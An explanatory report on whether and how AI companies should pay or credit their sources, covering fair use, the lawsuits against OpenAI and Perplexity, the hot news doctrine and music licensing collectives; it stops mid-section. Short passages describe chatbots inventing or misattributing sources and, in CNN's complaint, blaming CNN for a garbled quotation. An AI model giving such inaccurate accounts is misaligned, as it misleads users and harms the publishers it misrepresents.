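# Precedents for compensating and attributing the sources AI systems use

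## What AI systems take from their sources, and why payment is disputed

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their chatbots from text that other people wrote, including newspaper articles, books, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They use enormous quantities of it to make the model, the statistical program that produces a chatbot's sentences, and they use particular pages when a chatbot searches the web to answer a user's question. Most of this writing took paid work or unpaid time to produce. Publishers, authors and AI companies disagree about whether the companies owe anything for using it, and dozens of American lawsuits depend on the answer.

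The best-known litigation is in New York. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases went to one federal judge, Sidney Stein, in April 2025. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether OpenAI's copying was lawful, and that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on the question. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

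Disputes over paying sources are much older than AI. Radio stations once played songs without paying the songwriters, offices bought one copy of a journal and photocopied it, and news agencies rewrote each other's dispatches. The arrangements that followed are now offered as precedents for AI.

### Costly to produce, cheap to copy

Suppose a regional newspaper spends $80,000 on a four-month investigation by two reporters, who establish that the city's water department hid test results showing lead in the supply. Serving the finished article to one more reader costs almost nothing. If 200,000 people read it on the paper's site and each brings in 50 cents from advertising or subscriptions, the paper takes in $100,000 and can afford another investigation. If a rival site rewrites the article within an hour and draws away half those readers, the paper takes in $50,000 and loses $30,000, while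 the rival profits after paying only an hour's wages. The rival is free-riding, which means profiting from work that someone else paid to produce without sharing the cost.

The example understates the newspaper's disadvantage, since most rumours come to nothing and a copier pays for none of the failures. That uncertainty is part of the standard economic case for copyright. As *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, without exclusive rights no rational person would invest in work that is both expensive and likely to fail.

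Exclusive rights also limit access. Once the lead story exists, another reader costs the paper nothing, so when a resident gives up at a paywall, the city loses and no one saves any money. Copyright law has always been a compromise between encouraging new work and giving people access to it, which is why the rights expire and have exceptions. Some producers, such as the volunteers who write Wikipedia, don't work for money, but Wikipedia still depends on visits because its editors and donors start as visitors.

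Cooper and colleagues also distinguish the stock of existing information from the flow of new material, both of which AI companies want. The incentive argument applies directly to the flow but only indirectly to the stock. Paying for a 2015 article today can't affect whether it was written, but it can affect what today's writers expect for their own work.

### One story, used twice

Some months after the lead story runs, an AI company's crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects it along with millions of others. The company converts the page to plain text, filters the collection, moves it to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words in each passage. Software compares these with the word the reporter wrote, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next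 prediction slightly better. This process, called training, usually happens once per model, though developers often keep the collected text for later models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study by the agency that advises Congress on copyright, finds copying at nearly every step, from the first download to the temporary copies in each batch.

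Someone who asks the chatbot how lead gets into drinking water receives a few general paragraphs that name no sources, and the newspaper contributed an immeasurably small part of them. Occasionally, a model can reproduce a training text almost word for word, which engineers call memorization. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research in which one model had memorized at least 1 percent of a collection of more than 200 million documents. It also notes that a model is more likely to memorize duplicated text, as the newspaper's story about lead would be if fifty other sites reprinted it.

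Retrieval instead gives the model sources when a user asks a question. The morning after publication, a resident asks the chatbot whether the city's water is safe. The system writes a search query, sends it to a search engine, and adds the full text of the top results to the resident's question. The model then uses that text to write an answer. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office, a user asks which show won Outstanding Drama at the 2024 Emmys, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude fetches articles from CBS, Billboard and others through a third-party search engine. Some companies copy pages into their own database beforehand and search that. The researchers who introduced the technique did this with Wikipedia, which they split into 100-word pieces.

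The copying happens within hours of publication and can recur each time anyone asks. The reader sees the substance of the story, perhaps with a link to the newspaper and some of its phrasing. The newspaper also matters more to the result than it did in training. Nobody would notice a difference in the model if the company had left the lead story out of training, but the system could not have answered the question if it had failed to find the story on the morning after publication.

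The two uses overlap. One company usually does both, and a single request to a research tool such as OpenAI's Deep Research can set off five to thirty minutes of searching and copying. But they differ enough that people who agree about one often disagree about the other. Matthew Sag, a law professor, is a leading opponent of payment for training. In October 2026 he told Stein's court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. Yet in an earlier article he accepted that retrieval shows users a fair amount of direct quotation and light paraphrase, and that this makes a case for obtaining licences.

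### Wording, facts and fair use

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts. If a newspaper reveals that the water department hid its test results, anyone may report that fact, but republishing the article requires permission or a legal defence. Summaries fall between the two, and American courts have closely examined those that stay close to the original. One appeals court found nothing transformative in abstracts that were mostly direct translations of news articles.

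This division is awkward for a newspaper, because finding facts is the expensive part of its work and copyright doesn't protect them. The U.S. Copyright Office points to a decision on Google's scanning of books, in which the judges accepted that someone who wanted one fact might read it in a search result and never buy the book. They held that copyright doesn't protect against that kind of lost sale. The same reasoning would apply to a resident who learns the lead level from a chatbot.

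An AI company cannot rely on that point alone, however, because its systems copy whole articles, including the wording, before they produce any answer. It therefore relies on fair use, the American rule that some copying needs no permission. Congress wrote the rule into the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* in 1976, and a House committee acknowledged at the time that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged." Judges weigh at least four factors, and the copier has to prove that its use was fair.

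1. Purpose. What does the copier do with the work, and is it for profit? A use counts for more if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original's. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often qualify, and that retrieval is less likely to when the system produces summaries of news articles.
2. The kind of work. Judges protect a novel more strongly than a factual report, so this factor does the lead story little good.
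3. The amount. Both training and retrieval normally take the entire article. Copying the whole can still be reasonable if the purpose requires it and little of the text reaches the public.
4. The market. Does the copy, or would the practice if it became widespread, cost the rightsholder sales or licence fees? The Supreme Court has twice called this the most important factor. A reader whose need the chatbot's answer satisfies will not pay for the original, as the U.S. Copyright Office observes of retrieval. It also argues that a flood of machine-written work can harm a market without copying any one book in it, though it admits that this is "uncharted territory."

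Courts have so far disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In 2025, two California judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, although Cooper and colleagues note that one of the judges made clear he thought such training would generally be illegal and that the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

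In Stein's court, OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles rather than reproduce them, and the publishers reply that the result competes with their work. The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. It also urges judges to assess internal training separately from what a chatbot shows the public, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages to reproduce them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

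### Credit, tracing and payment

Wikimedia complains that chatbots ignore the conditions for reusing Wikipedia's text, but it is not asking for money. Anyone may reuse the text for free if they name the source and release the result under the same open licence. The complaint helps separate three things that arguments about AI often confuse.

Credit means naming or linking the source where the reader can see it. Retrieval makes this fairly easy because the system has a list of the pages it just fetched, but credit can still go wrong. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots citing a page that took its information from elsewhere, attaching invented claims to a real source, or making up the source. In the first case, the resident asking about lead would see a link to the rival site that rewrote the story.

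Tracing means measuring how much each source contributed to an output. A list of links does not do this, because a chatbot may list six sources and have taken everything of substance from one. Tracing is harder for training data, because an article's contribution is spread across billions of numbers in the model. Sag argues that there is no reliable way to determine which works shaped a given answer.

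A publisher can sell access to its archive for a lump sum without anyone knowing which answer drew on which article. Credit can substitute for payment in some trades but is nearly worthless in others. Academic careers depend partly on citations, whereas a newspaper needs readers to click the link.

### Where the positions divide

Nearly all the disagreement about payment concerns four questions, and the most basic is whether unpaid use reduces the supply of information. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a pessimistic scenario in which people ask a chatbot instead of visiting the pages it draws on, those pages lose advertising, subscriptions and donations, the people behind them cut quality or give up, and chatbots run short of new material. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) uses Wikipedia as its example and criticizes courts for counting what society gains from AI but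 not what it loses if the sources weaken. Several studies have measured falling traffic to publishers' sites, but a drop in visits does not show that less is being written. Sag calls the harms that the plaintiffs allege in New York largely unsupported.

How AI companies can pay for sources also depends on whether anyone can trace how the sources are used. If so, a company can pay by the article, much as a streaming service pays by the play. If not, it has to base payments on a proxy, such as a survey of what people read or a publisher's market share, and any proxy will favour some recipients over others.

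Payments may not reach the people who wrote the material. The newspaper probably holds the rights to the lead story, so its two reporters may receive nothing. Sag points out that the discussion site Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts, even though the users own the copyright. Individual deals also suit large publishers best, because a blogger cannot negotiate with every AI company, and no AI company would want to deal with so many bloggers separately.

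A final question is whether publishers and authors can refuse to let AI systems use their work. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out, and European Union law lets rightsholders opt out of the automated mining of their texts. Cooper and colleagues report that the bots that fetch pages for retrieval increasingly ignore such requests. Owners would have no legal right to refuse copying that was found to be fair use or was covered by a licence imposed by law, though they would be paid under the licence. A newspaper that blocks every crawler may also disappear from the places where people now look for news.

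Each established remedy suits a different view of what AI systems take from their sources and whether they owe payment for it. Supporters of the hot news doctrine would give those who gather fresh news a short-lived right to stop competitors from using it, including the facts. Some want a blanket licence like those of the music societies, in which one fee covers everything in a collective's repertoire and the collective divides the income. The organizations that license photocopying propose adding AI use to the permissions they already sell to companies and universities. Others want legislatures to set the payment through a levy on AI services, a statutory licence that no rightsholder can refuse, or a collective licence that binds non-members unless they opt out. Australia and Canada passed laws to make large platforms bargain with news publishers, and some publishers want similar rules for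 AI companies. Opponents of these remedies argue that training, at least, calls for no payment, because it takes nothing protected by copyright from any one work and because no market could license the whole internet.

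## A short-lived right against rivals: the hot news doctrine

The newspaper that broke the lead story spent its $80,000 finding facts, but copyright protects only its wording. Hot news misappropriation, a claim under American state law, covers the facts themselves. It lets a business that gathers time-sensitive news stop a competitor from reselling that news while it is still fresh.

Supporters of the hot news claim want the law to restore some of the head start that publishers used to have over rivals. A nineteenth-century paper that spotted a rival's scoop had to write its own version, set it in type and print it, and by then many readers had bought the original. That delay helped pay for the reporting, and no law was needed to create it. The telegraph shortened the delay, and a chatbot that fetches and rewrites an article within minutes leaves almost none.

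The right they ask for is much smaller than copyright, which lasts 95 years for an article by a newspaper's own staff. A hot news right would last for hours or days and bind only commercial competitors. Readers could still repeat the news to anyone, and rivals could send their own reporters to the water department. The newspaper also wouldn't have to trace its article's influence through a model's weights, because its server logs who fetched the page and when.

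Lawmakers protected news for short periods before American judges did. In 1871, when long-distance telegrams were very expensive, the British colony of Victoria gave newspapers 24 hours' exclusive use of news that reached them by telegraph from outside Australia. Several other Australian colonies later set their own fixed periods.

### The wire services go to court

The American doctrine dates from the First World War. The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of about 950 daily newspapers, spent about $3.5 million a year on gathering news. Its commercial rival, the International News Service (INS), spent about $2 million and supplied about 400 papers. Foreign governments had cut INS off from news in their countries and from their telegraph cables, so it had trouble getting news of the war.

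AP accused INS of taking its stories by bribing employees of AP newspapers, persuading AP members to break the cooperative's rules, and copying from early editions and newspapers' public bulletin boards. The trial judge forbade the first two practices but hesitated over the third, because anyone could read a bulletin board or buy a newspaper. Only the copying reached the U.S. Supreme Court, in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918).

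Time zones made the copying profitable. When a New York paper went on sale at 6 a.m., it was 3 a.m. in San Francisco. INS could buy the paper and telegraph the news west, where its customers could print it as early as AP's members did, and occasionally earlier. AP held no copyright in the dispatches, which it said were too numerous to register, and INS often rewrote them anyway.

Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, agreed that nobody owns the news. A report of current events is "the history of the day", and the first person to report an event gets no exclusive right to tell the public about it. But Pitney thought INS was wrong to treat itself as a member of the public, because the two agencies were competitors that gathered news at great expense and sold it. As between them, he called news "quasi property". He wrote that INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown", and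 if anyone could do the same, publishing news would bring in too little to pay for gathering it. Pitney therefore upheld an order that kept INS from using AP's news until its commercial value had passed.

Pitney also limited the right in ways that matter for AI. Someone who buys a newspaper may pass on its contents for free. A competitor may treat a rival's story as a tip, investigate it and sell what the investigation finds, as AP admitted doing with INS's stories. INS never credited AP, and Pitney held that this made the wrong worse, but that taking the news would have been unfair even if INS had named its source.

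Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Justice Joseph McKenna, disagreed on that point. He saw no property in published facts, however much they cost to find. He objected to the false impression that INS had done the reporting. Ordinary fraud of this kind passes off the seller's goods as someone else's, whereas INS had passed off AP's news as its own. Holmes thought INS could correct this misstatement by telling the truth, so he would have barred it from publishing AP's news for some hours unless it gave AP express credit. He left the trial judge to set the number of hours. Under his rule, a chatbot that clearly named the newspaper could report the lead story at once without paying.

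Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented, began from a general rule that knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" once its owner has published it. Copyright and patents are exceptions, and news fell under neither. He pointed out that the law often lets a business profit from work it never paid for, as when it follows a pioneer into a new market or sets up in a city that another firm's product made famous.

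Brandeis nevertheless called the injustice to AP "obvious". He objected that judges could not design the remedy. AP admitted new members only with the votes of four-fifths of its members or of its directors, and judges had no means of finding out how many of the 400 papers could have joined, or how many readers would lose prompt news of the war. Congress could investigate such questions, and had already considered the problem in 1884. A Senate bill that year would have given newspapers eight hours' protection for items of more than 100 words, but the committee that examined it recommended against passing it.

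### How the doctrine shrank

The 1918 decision was binding law for twenty years. It rested on federal common law, the rules that federal judges had developed without a statute, and the Supreme Court largely abolished that body of law in 1938 in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. States could still adopt Pitney's reasoning, and New York's courts readily did, extending it to radio broadcasts of operas and baseball games. By 1950 a New York court was describing the principle as protection against "any form of commercial immorality".

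Congress ended that expansion when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. Under the new act, federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, a state claim if the claim concerns the type of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already grants, such as the right to control copying.

Copyright covers newspaper articles, and courts apply the rule's first condition to the whole article, including the facts in it. A state therefore cannot protect those facts merely because federal law doesn't. Judges reason that Congress meant facts to be free and that state protection would undo that choice. But in a report on the 1976 act, a House committee said that states should be able to act against a competitor who consistently takes the facts of "hot" news, and it cited the 1918 case.

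Twenty years later a dispute over basketball scores forced a federal appeals court in New York to decide how wide that opening was. Motorola sold a $200 pager called SportsTrax that displayed the scores of National Basketball Association (NBA) games two or three minutes after each change. A partner company, STATS, paid people to watch the games on television or listen on the radio and type in the scores. Judge Ralph Winter (1997), in *NBA v. Motorola, Inc*, rejected the New York rulings on commercial immorality, because copying that is merely unfair is what copyright law already deals with. A hot news claim survives, he held, only if:

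1. the plaintiff gathers or generates information at a cost;
2. the information is time-sensitive;
3. the defendant's use of it is free-riding on the plaintiff's efforts;
4. the defendant competes directly with a product or service of the plaintiff's;
5. such free-riding, by the defendant and others, would reduce the incentive to produce the product so far that its existence or quality would be substantially threatened.

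The NBA lost because STATS was not free-riding. The NBA had its own service for distributing game statistics and planned a pager version, but STATS paid its own people to collect scores instead of taking them from that service. Winter added that if STATS had copied scores from a rival NBA pager, it would have been free-riding, and might have made the NBA's service unprofitable. He also justified the claim differently from Pitney, who had written about conscience and fairness. Winter wrote that the 1918 case "is not about ethics". In his view, the claim existed so that someone would go on collecting news for the public.

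The same court narrowed the claim further in a dispute between three banks, Barclays, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, and the website Theflyonthewall.com, known as Fly. The banks spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research and sent clients recommendations to buy or sell particular shares, mostly between midnight and 7 a.m. Their salespeople then phoned clients, hoping to earn a commission on the trade before the market reacted. Fly charged subscribers $25 to $50 a month for headlines that included the recommendations, which it usually published before the market opened at 9:30 a.m.

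The trial judge, Denise Cote, found that Fly was free-riding and, in March 2010, ordered the kind of short delay that supporters of the doctrine have in mind. According to Insurance Journal (2010), Fly had to wait until 10 a.m. to report recommendations issued before the market opened, and at least two hours to report those issued later in the day.

The appeals court threw out the order. Judge Robert Sack (2011), in *Barclays Capital Inc v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc*, distinguished making news from breaking it. AP had gathered facts by reporting, and INS had sold them as its own. The banks had created their recommendations themselves, and a downgrade by Morgan Stanley was an event that Fly could report, much as newspapers report the winners of the Tony Awards. Fly also named the bank with each recommendation, and had to, because subscribers would not pay for Fly's own opinions. About half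 of its 28 employees worked on collecting and producing the headlines, which Sack treated as a real cost of reporting. The commissions that the banks lost went mostly to other brokers, not to Fly.

Sack also said that Winter's five-part test did not bind later courts, because Winter had stated it inconsistently. In one version the plaintiff must show a threat to the "existence or quality" of its product, and in another a threat to its "very existence", which is much harder to prove. Judge Reena Raggi agreed with the result, but she thought that the test was binding and that the banks had failed it because they did not compete directly with Fly.

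The court did not abolish the claim. Google and Twitter had urged it to, calling hot news an "end-run" around the Constitution's copyright clause, and Sack replied that the NBA decision prevented him. He said the claim might succeed if a firm collected facts about the whole industry's recommendations and a rival copied them from the firm's service. He also said the facts of the 1918 case were closer to those of AP's 2008 suit against All Headline News, a website that AP accused of rewriting its stories. A New York judge had let AP's hot news claim in that suit go forward.

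### The test applied to AI

Suppose an AI search service fetches the newspaper's lead story ten minutes after publication and gives residents a rewritten version. The newspaper can show what the reporting cost and that the story was worth most on the first morning, although people will keep asking about their water for weeks.

The newspaper has a stronger free-riding argument than the banks had, because its reporters broke news that the water department made, and they did the kind of work that AP did. The service would answer that it credits the newspaper with a link and that it runs a large and expensive operation of its own. The size of its operation is a weak defence, because INS also had a large operation. The court in the NBA case looked at who bore the cost of collecting the particular facts, and the service's only cost here was a web request. The link is a better defence. Pitney held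 that credit did not cure the wrong, but Sack defined the wrong partly as selling the news as one's own, and a judge who follows Sack could treat an honest attribution as enough.

Whether an AI company competes directly with news publishers depends on its product. In its complaint in *Cable News Network, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), CNN quotes the AI search company Perplexity inviting users to "Skip the links" in favour of a single comprehensive answer. Given that advertising, Perplexity would struggle to deny that it competes with news sites. The maker of a general chatbot that writes code and recipes and occasionally answers questions about the news has more room to argue that it doesn't, though the effect is the same when someone reads the chatbot's answer instead of the article.

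The fifth part is where the newspaper needs evidence. In the earlier example, the story earned $100,000 from 200,000 readers and cost $80,000, so the paper breaks even if it loses 20 percent of them. If one service takes 5 percent, the paper still makes $15,000 and the service looks harmless. If ten services each take 5 percent, the paper loses $30,000. Winter's wording covers free-riding by others as well as the defendant, so the newspaper may count the losses from all ten together. But it would have to show that readers left because of the chatbots, and that other income, such as subscriptions from people who value the paper's investigations, did not make up the difference.

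A hot news claim over a model trained on old articles fails much earlier. Suppose the company collects the lead story eight months after publication and trains on it. By then every rival has reported the story and it is no longer news, so the claim fails on time-sensitivity whatever the newspaper can prove about cost or competition. The claim also has a preemption problem, because the newspaper is now complaining that someone copied its text, which is a copyright claim. Hot news is a remedy for retrieval in the first hours or days, and novelists, musicians and the owners of archives can't use it at all.

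### The New York Times loses the claim

In its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times claimed hot news misappropriation of both its news reporting and the product recommendations of Wirecutter, its consumer review site. On April 4, 2025, Judge Stein dismissed both claims as preempted, according to the lawyer Kieran McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*. The dismissal was with prejudice, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), so the publishers cannot amend the claims and bring them back before him.

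Both halves of the claim fitted the surviving doctrine poorly. A Wirecutter verdict on the best dishwasher is an opinion the Times creates, like a bank's rating of a share, and it stays useful for months. The news half was closer to the 1918 case, but the suit was mainly about training on a huge archive and about passages the models reproduced, and copyright law already governs both. McCarthy thinks the publishers also chose the wrong place to sue, because New York's federal courts are the most inclined to find such claims preempted.

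Stein left the publishers' main copyright claims standing, but on the same day he dismissed a copyright claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over outputs that abridged its articles. In comments on McCarthy's review, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that this greatly reduces the number of answers the publishers can sue over, because chatbots summarize far more often than they reproduce. A summary that takes the facts but not the wording may escape both laws, because copyright doesn't cover it and preemption blocks the state claim that would.

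The ruling does not settle how a court would treat an AI service that sells rewritten versions of the morning's news. It binds no other judge, and the appeals court's decisions, which do bind judges in New York, still recognize the claim where a competitor takes facts the plaintiff gathered. Courts elsewhere could be more generous to plaintiffs. Stein has shown no sign of changing his approach, and in December 2025 he also held that copyright law preempted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

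### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity is closer to INS than OpenAI's training is. Its answers depend on retrieval, and it promotes itself as a way to follow the news. Several publishers have sued it in New York:

- Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the publisher of the New York Post, in 2024
- Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, in September 2025
- the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times, in December 2025
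- CNN, on May 28, 2026

CNN's suit against Perplexity makes three copyright infringement claims and two trademark claims. It makes no hot news claim, although at least one commentary has presented it as a hot news case. The copyright claims cover the copies Perplexity makes for its search index, the answers it writes from them, and, as a fallback, its responsibility for infringement by its users. CNN alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 of its articles, videos and other works. In one example, Perplexity's free search engine declined to supply the full text of an article, but its paid service for software developers returned it.

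CNN's complaint nonetheless repeats the reasoning of 1918. It accuses Perplexity of "free riding" on CNN's reporting, which takes about 3,500 employees and 36 bureaus to produce. It cites press figures that in 2024 Perplexity paid $48 million for cloud computing, $19 million for staff and $8 million to Anthropic and OpenAI for the use of their models, and it says CNN received nothing. It also predicts a downward spiral in which lower revenue reduces reporting, which lowers revenue further. This prediction closely matches the fifth part of Winter's test, but CNN offers it only as evidence of harm under copyright. The New York Times also accuses Perplexity of free-riding, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026).

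CNN doesn't explain why it left out a hot news claim, but there are two likely reasons. The Times had lost that claim in the same courthouse a year earlier. Copyright law also lets CNN seek statutory damages, because it has registered its articles. These are sums set by law that a publisher can collect without proving its losses. But a copyright claim requires CNN to show that Perplexity's answers took its expression. If Perplexity reported only the bare facts, with a link, CNN would lose much of its case about the answers, but not its case about the index copies.

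In its trademark claims, CNN accuses Perplexity of passing off its own mistakes as CNN's, the reverse of Holmes's complaint that INS passed off AP's work as its own. When a user asked for quotations from the football manager Mikel Arteta, Perplexity produced a garbled sentence and suggested that CNN had transcribed it wrongly. CNN also says the chatbot told users that a paid Perplexity plan included CNN's premium content, which it does not.

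Perplexity asked a court in March 2026 to dismiss claims over its search engine, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*. It had earlier failed to get the Dow Jones case dismissed or moved to California.

### Objections to reviving the right

Since Brandeis, critics of the doctrine have worried most that it would keep facts from the public. The story about lead in tap water is a hard case for the doctrine's supporters, because a resident who asks a chatbot at noon whether the water is safe for a baby needs the answer at noon. Financial news raises a different problem because, as Sack noted, the banks were in effect asking a court to help one group of traders profit from another group's ignorance.

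Supporters answer, as Pitney did, that the right only delays commercial rivals and leaves everyone else free to spread the news. The newspaper, its readers and the city can all warn the resident. This answer works for most stories but less well for emergencies, when delay can hurt people. A statute could make an exception for public safety, or it could adopt Holmes's rule for emergencies and let a service report them at once if it names and links to the source.

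No one has settled how long the right should last. The order that Pitney upheld ran until AP's news had lost its commercial value, and he conceded that a specified time might be better. Cote could pick 10 a.m. because the stock market opens at 9:30 and the value of a tip falls quickly after that. News in general has no similar cutoff. Two hours would protect a football result but do little for a four-month investigation. A week would protect the investigation but keep an election result out of chatbots for far too long. A legislature can choose a fixed period, as Victoria did, but any single period will be wrong for many stories. The European Union's press publishers' right avoids this problem by covering wording and not bare facts, but that leaves the facts, which are expensive to gather, unprotected.

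Journalists are also in a poor position to complain, since newsrooms have long rewritten each other's stories. CNN's complaint quotes a 1990 report that newsrooms across the country monitored its broadcasts continuously. Even Fly sued a competitor for hot news misappropriation while defending itself against the banks.

The best reply is Pitney's distinction between using a story as a tip and copying it. A reporter who sees the lead story and phones the water department to confirm it has added work and perhaps caught a mistake, while a chatbot that paraphrases the page has done neither. An AI service that read the story and then found the test results on the city's own website would be using the newspaper as a tip, so the distinction would allow it. But many sites publish quick rewrites with no phone call, and a court that applied the distinction evenly would have to stop them too. Foley &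 Lardner's *U.S. District Court Tries to Slow the Speed of Information* explains that in the Barclays case, Cote decided that similar conduct by other companies didn't excuse Fly but did justify a more limited order.

State law is poorly suited to this kind of protection. An AI service answers questions in every state, so a right that existed in New York but not in Florida would give it conflicting duties. Sack cited such differences between states as one reason to read the exception narrowly. A federal statute would solve that problem, but Congress would have to justify exclusive rights in facts, and Pitney himself doubted that the Constitution's copyright clause was meant to allow them.

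Brandeis suggested that Congress might protect a news agency only if the agency agreed to supply its news "at reasonable rates and without discrimination" to every paper that asked. He was thinking of AP, whose members could keep rivals out. The same condition would stop a large publisher from selling its fresh reporting to one AI company and refusing the others. It would also turn a right to block competitors into a right to charge them, and someone would have to decide what rate was reasonable.

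## One licence for a whole repertoire: music performing rights organizations

Brandeis's condition of open supply at a reasonable rate never became law for news, but American songwriters have worked under a similar rule since 1950. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), a performing rights organization (PRO), must license any radio station or restaurant that asks, and a federal judge sets the price if the two sides can't agree. More than a million songwriters and music publishers let ASCAP license public performances of their work. It sells blanket licences to its whole repertoire and divides the income among its members.

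The main argument for pooling rights is that it lowers the cost of making deals. Suppose a bar plays music by 1,500 songwriters in a year, and each of them would accept $2. If each agreement takes half an hour of the manager's time at $20 an hour, the bar spends $15,000 on bargaining to pay out $3,000. It will play the songs without permission or turn the music off. If 1,000 bars each dealt separately with the same 1,500 songwriters, they would need 1.5 million agreements. With a collective, they would need 2,500, one for each songwriter and one for each bar.

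Pooling also makes enforcement affordable, since a collective can employ people to visit all the bars that no songwriter could visit alone. Because the fee doesn't rise with each extra song, the bar has no reason to play less music, which avoids the waste that paywalls cause.

### Getting restaurants to pay

Congress gave composers control over public performances of their music in 1897, and in 1909 it limited the right to performances "for profit". Hardly any hotel or restaurant paid. In 1914 the operetta composer Victor Herbert, the lawyer Nathan Burkan and a small group of colleagues founded ASCAP in New York to change that. Their model was a French society that had collected payments for songwriters since 1851.

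Restaurants answered that they sold food and that their guests paid nothing for the music. Herbert sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant whose singers had performed a song from his show *Sweethearts*. He lost in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917). "If music did not pay it would be given up," Justice Holmes wrote, and a restaurant that hired musicians to attract diners was performing for profit.

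Before that ruling, a restaurant could risk refusing an ASCAP licence. Afterwards, refusing meant a lawsuit the restaurant would probably lose, so a licence became the cheaper choice. Even so, ASCAP paid its members no royalties until 1921.

### Radio, BMI and the antitrust decrees

Courts held in the 1920s that a radio station performed music for profit even if its listeners paid nothing, and ASCAP began charging stations a percentage of their advertising income. By the end of the 1930s, radio supplied more than half of ASCAP's revenue, and its repertoire included almost every popular American song. ASCAP then proposed a contract for 1941 that would have roughly doubled what broadcasters paid.

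The broadcasters had prepared for this by setting up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939 and spending the next year building its catalogue. BMI signed up country and blues writers whom ASCAP had neglected. On January 1, 1941, the NBC and CBS networks stopped playing ASCAP's songs. For ten months listeners heard BMI's new songs and old ones whose copyright had expired, including a great deal of Stephen Foster. Audiences kept listening, and in October ASCAP settled for much less than it had demanded.

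The US government was meanwhile suing both organizations for restraining trade. It objected that songwriters who should have competed with one another were selling through one agent at one price. ASCAP and BMI settled in 1941 by accepting consent decrees, which are court orders that both sides agree to and a judge enforces. The government substantially rewrote ASCAP's decree in 1950, and its main terms still apply:

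- ASCAP's rights are non-exclusive, so a songwriter may also license a station directly.
- ASCAP must license anyone who applies, and must charge similar users similar prices.
- A broadcaster may choose to pay only for the programmes that use ASCAP's music, at a price that makes this a genuine alternative to the blanket licence.
- If the two sides do not agree on a fee within 60 days, the applicant may ask the federal court in Manhattan to set a reasonable one. ASCAP has to prove that its own figure is reasonable.

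Lawyers call the court in this role the rate court. BMI's decree gained the same procedure only in 1994.

American cinemas, by contrast, pay ASCAP nothing for the music in films. A judge ruled in 1948 that ASCAP had broken antitrust law by charging them for it, and the 1950 decree ended the practice. A film's producer already hires the composer and can buy the performance right in the same contract, so ASCAP's pooled licence saved little trouble.

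### Why the blanket licence survived

CBS, which had helped found BMI, sued both organizations in 1969. It wanted to pay for each song it used on television and argued that a blanket licence was price-fixing. American law treats ordinary price-fixing as illegal per se, which means courts will not consider any justification for it. An appeals court agreed with CBS.

The Supreme Court disagreed in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979). Justice Byron White accepted that the members of a PRO fix a price together in the literal sense. But he thought the blanket licence was partly a different product from the songs in it, because it let a broadcaster use millions of works immediately, without planning ahead or risking a lawsuit over any of them. No single songwriter could sell such a licence, and someone had to set its price. White also relied on the decree, which let CBS approach songwriters directly.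 The Court therefore sent the case back for judgment under the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. When the case was reheard, ASCAP and BMI won because CBS had not shown that it could not get direct licences.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, would have ruled against the PROs. He pointed out that a network with a blanket licence pays nothing extra for one more song, so an unknown songwriter can't win a place in a programme by charging less than a famous one. Having no extra charge per song makes the licence convenient for the user, but it also removes price competition among the sellers.

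### How a PRO divides the money

How the fee is calculated depends on the user. A commercial radio station pays ASCAP and BMI each roughly 2 percent of its revenue. A bar or restaurant usually pays according to its capacity and how it uses music, with a higher fee for live bands than for background recordings.

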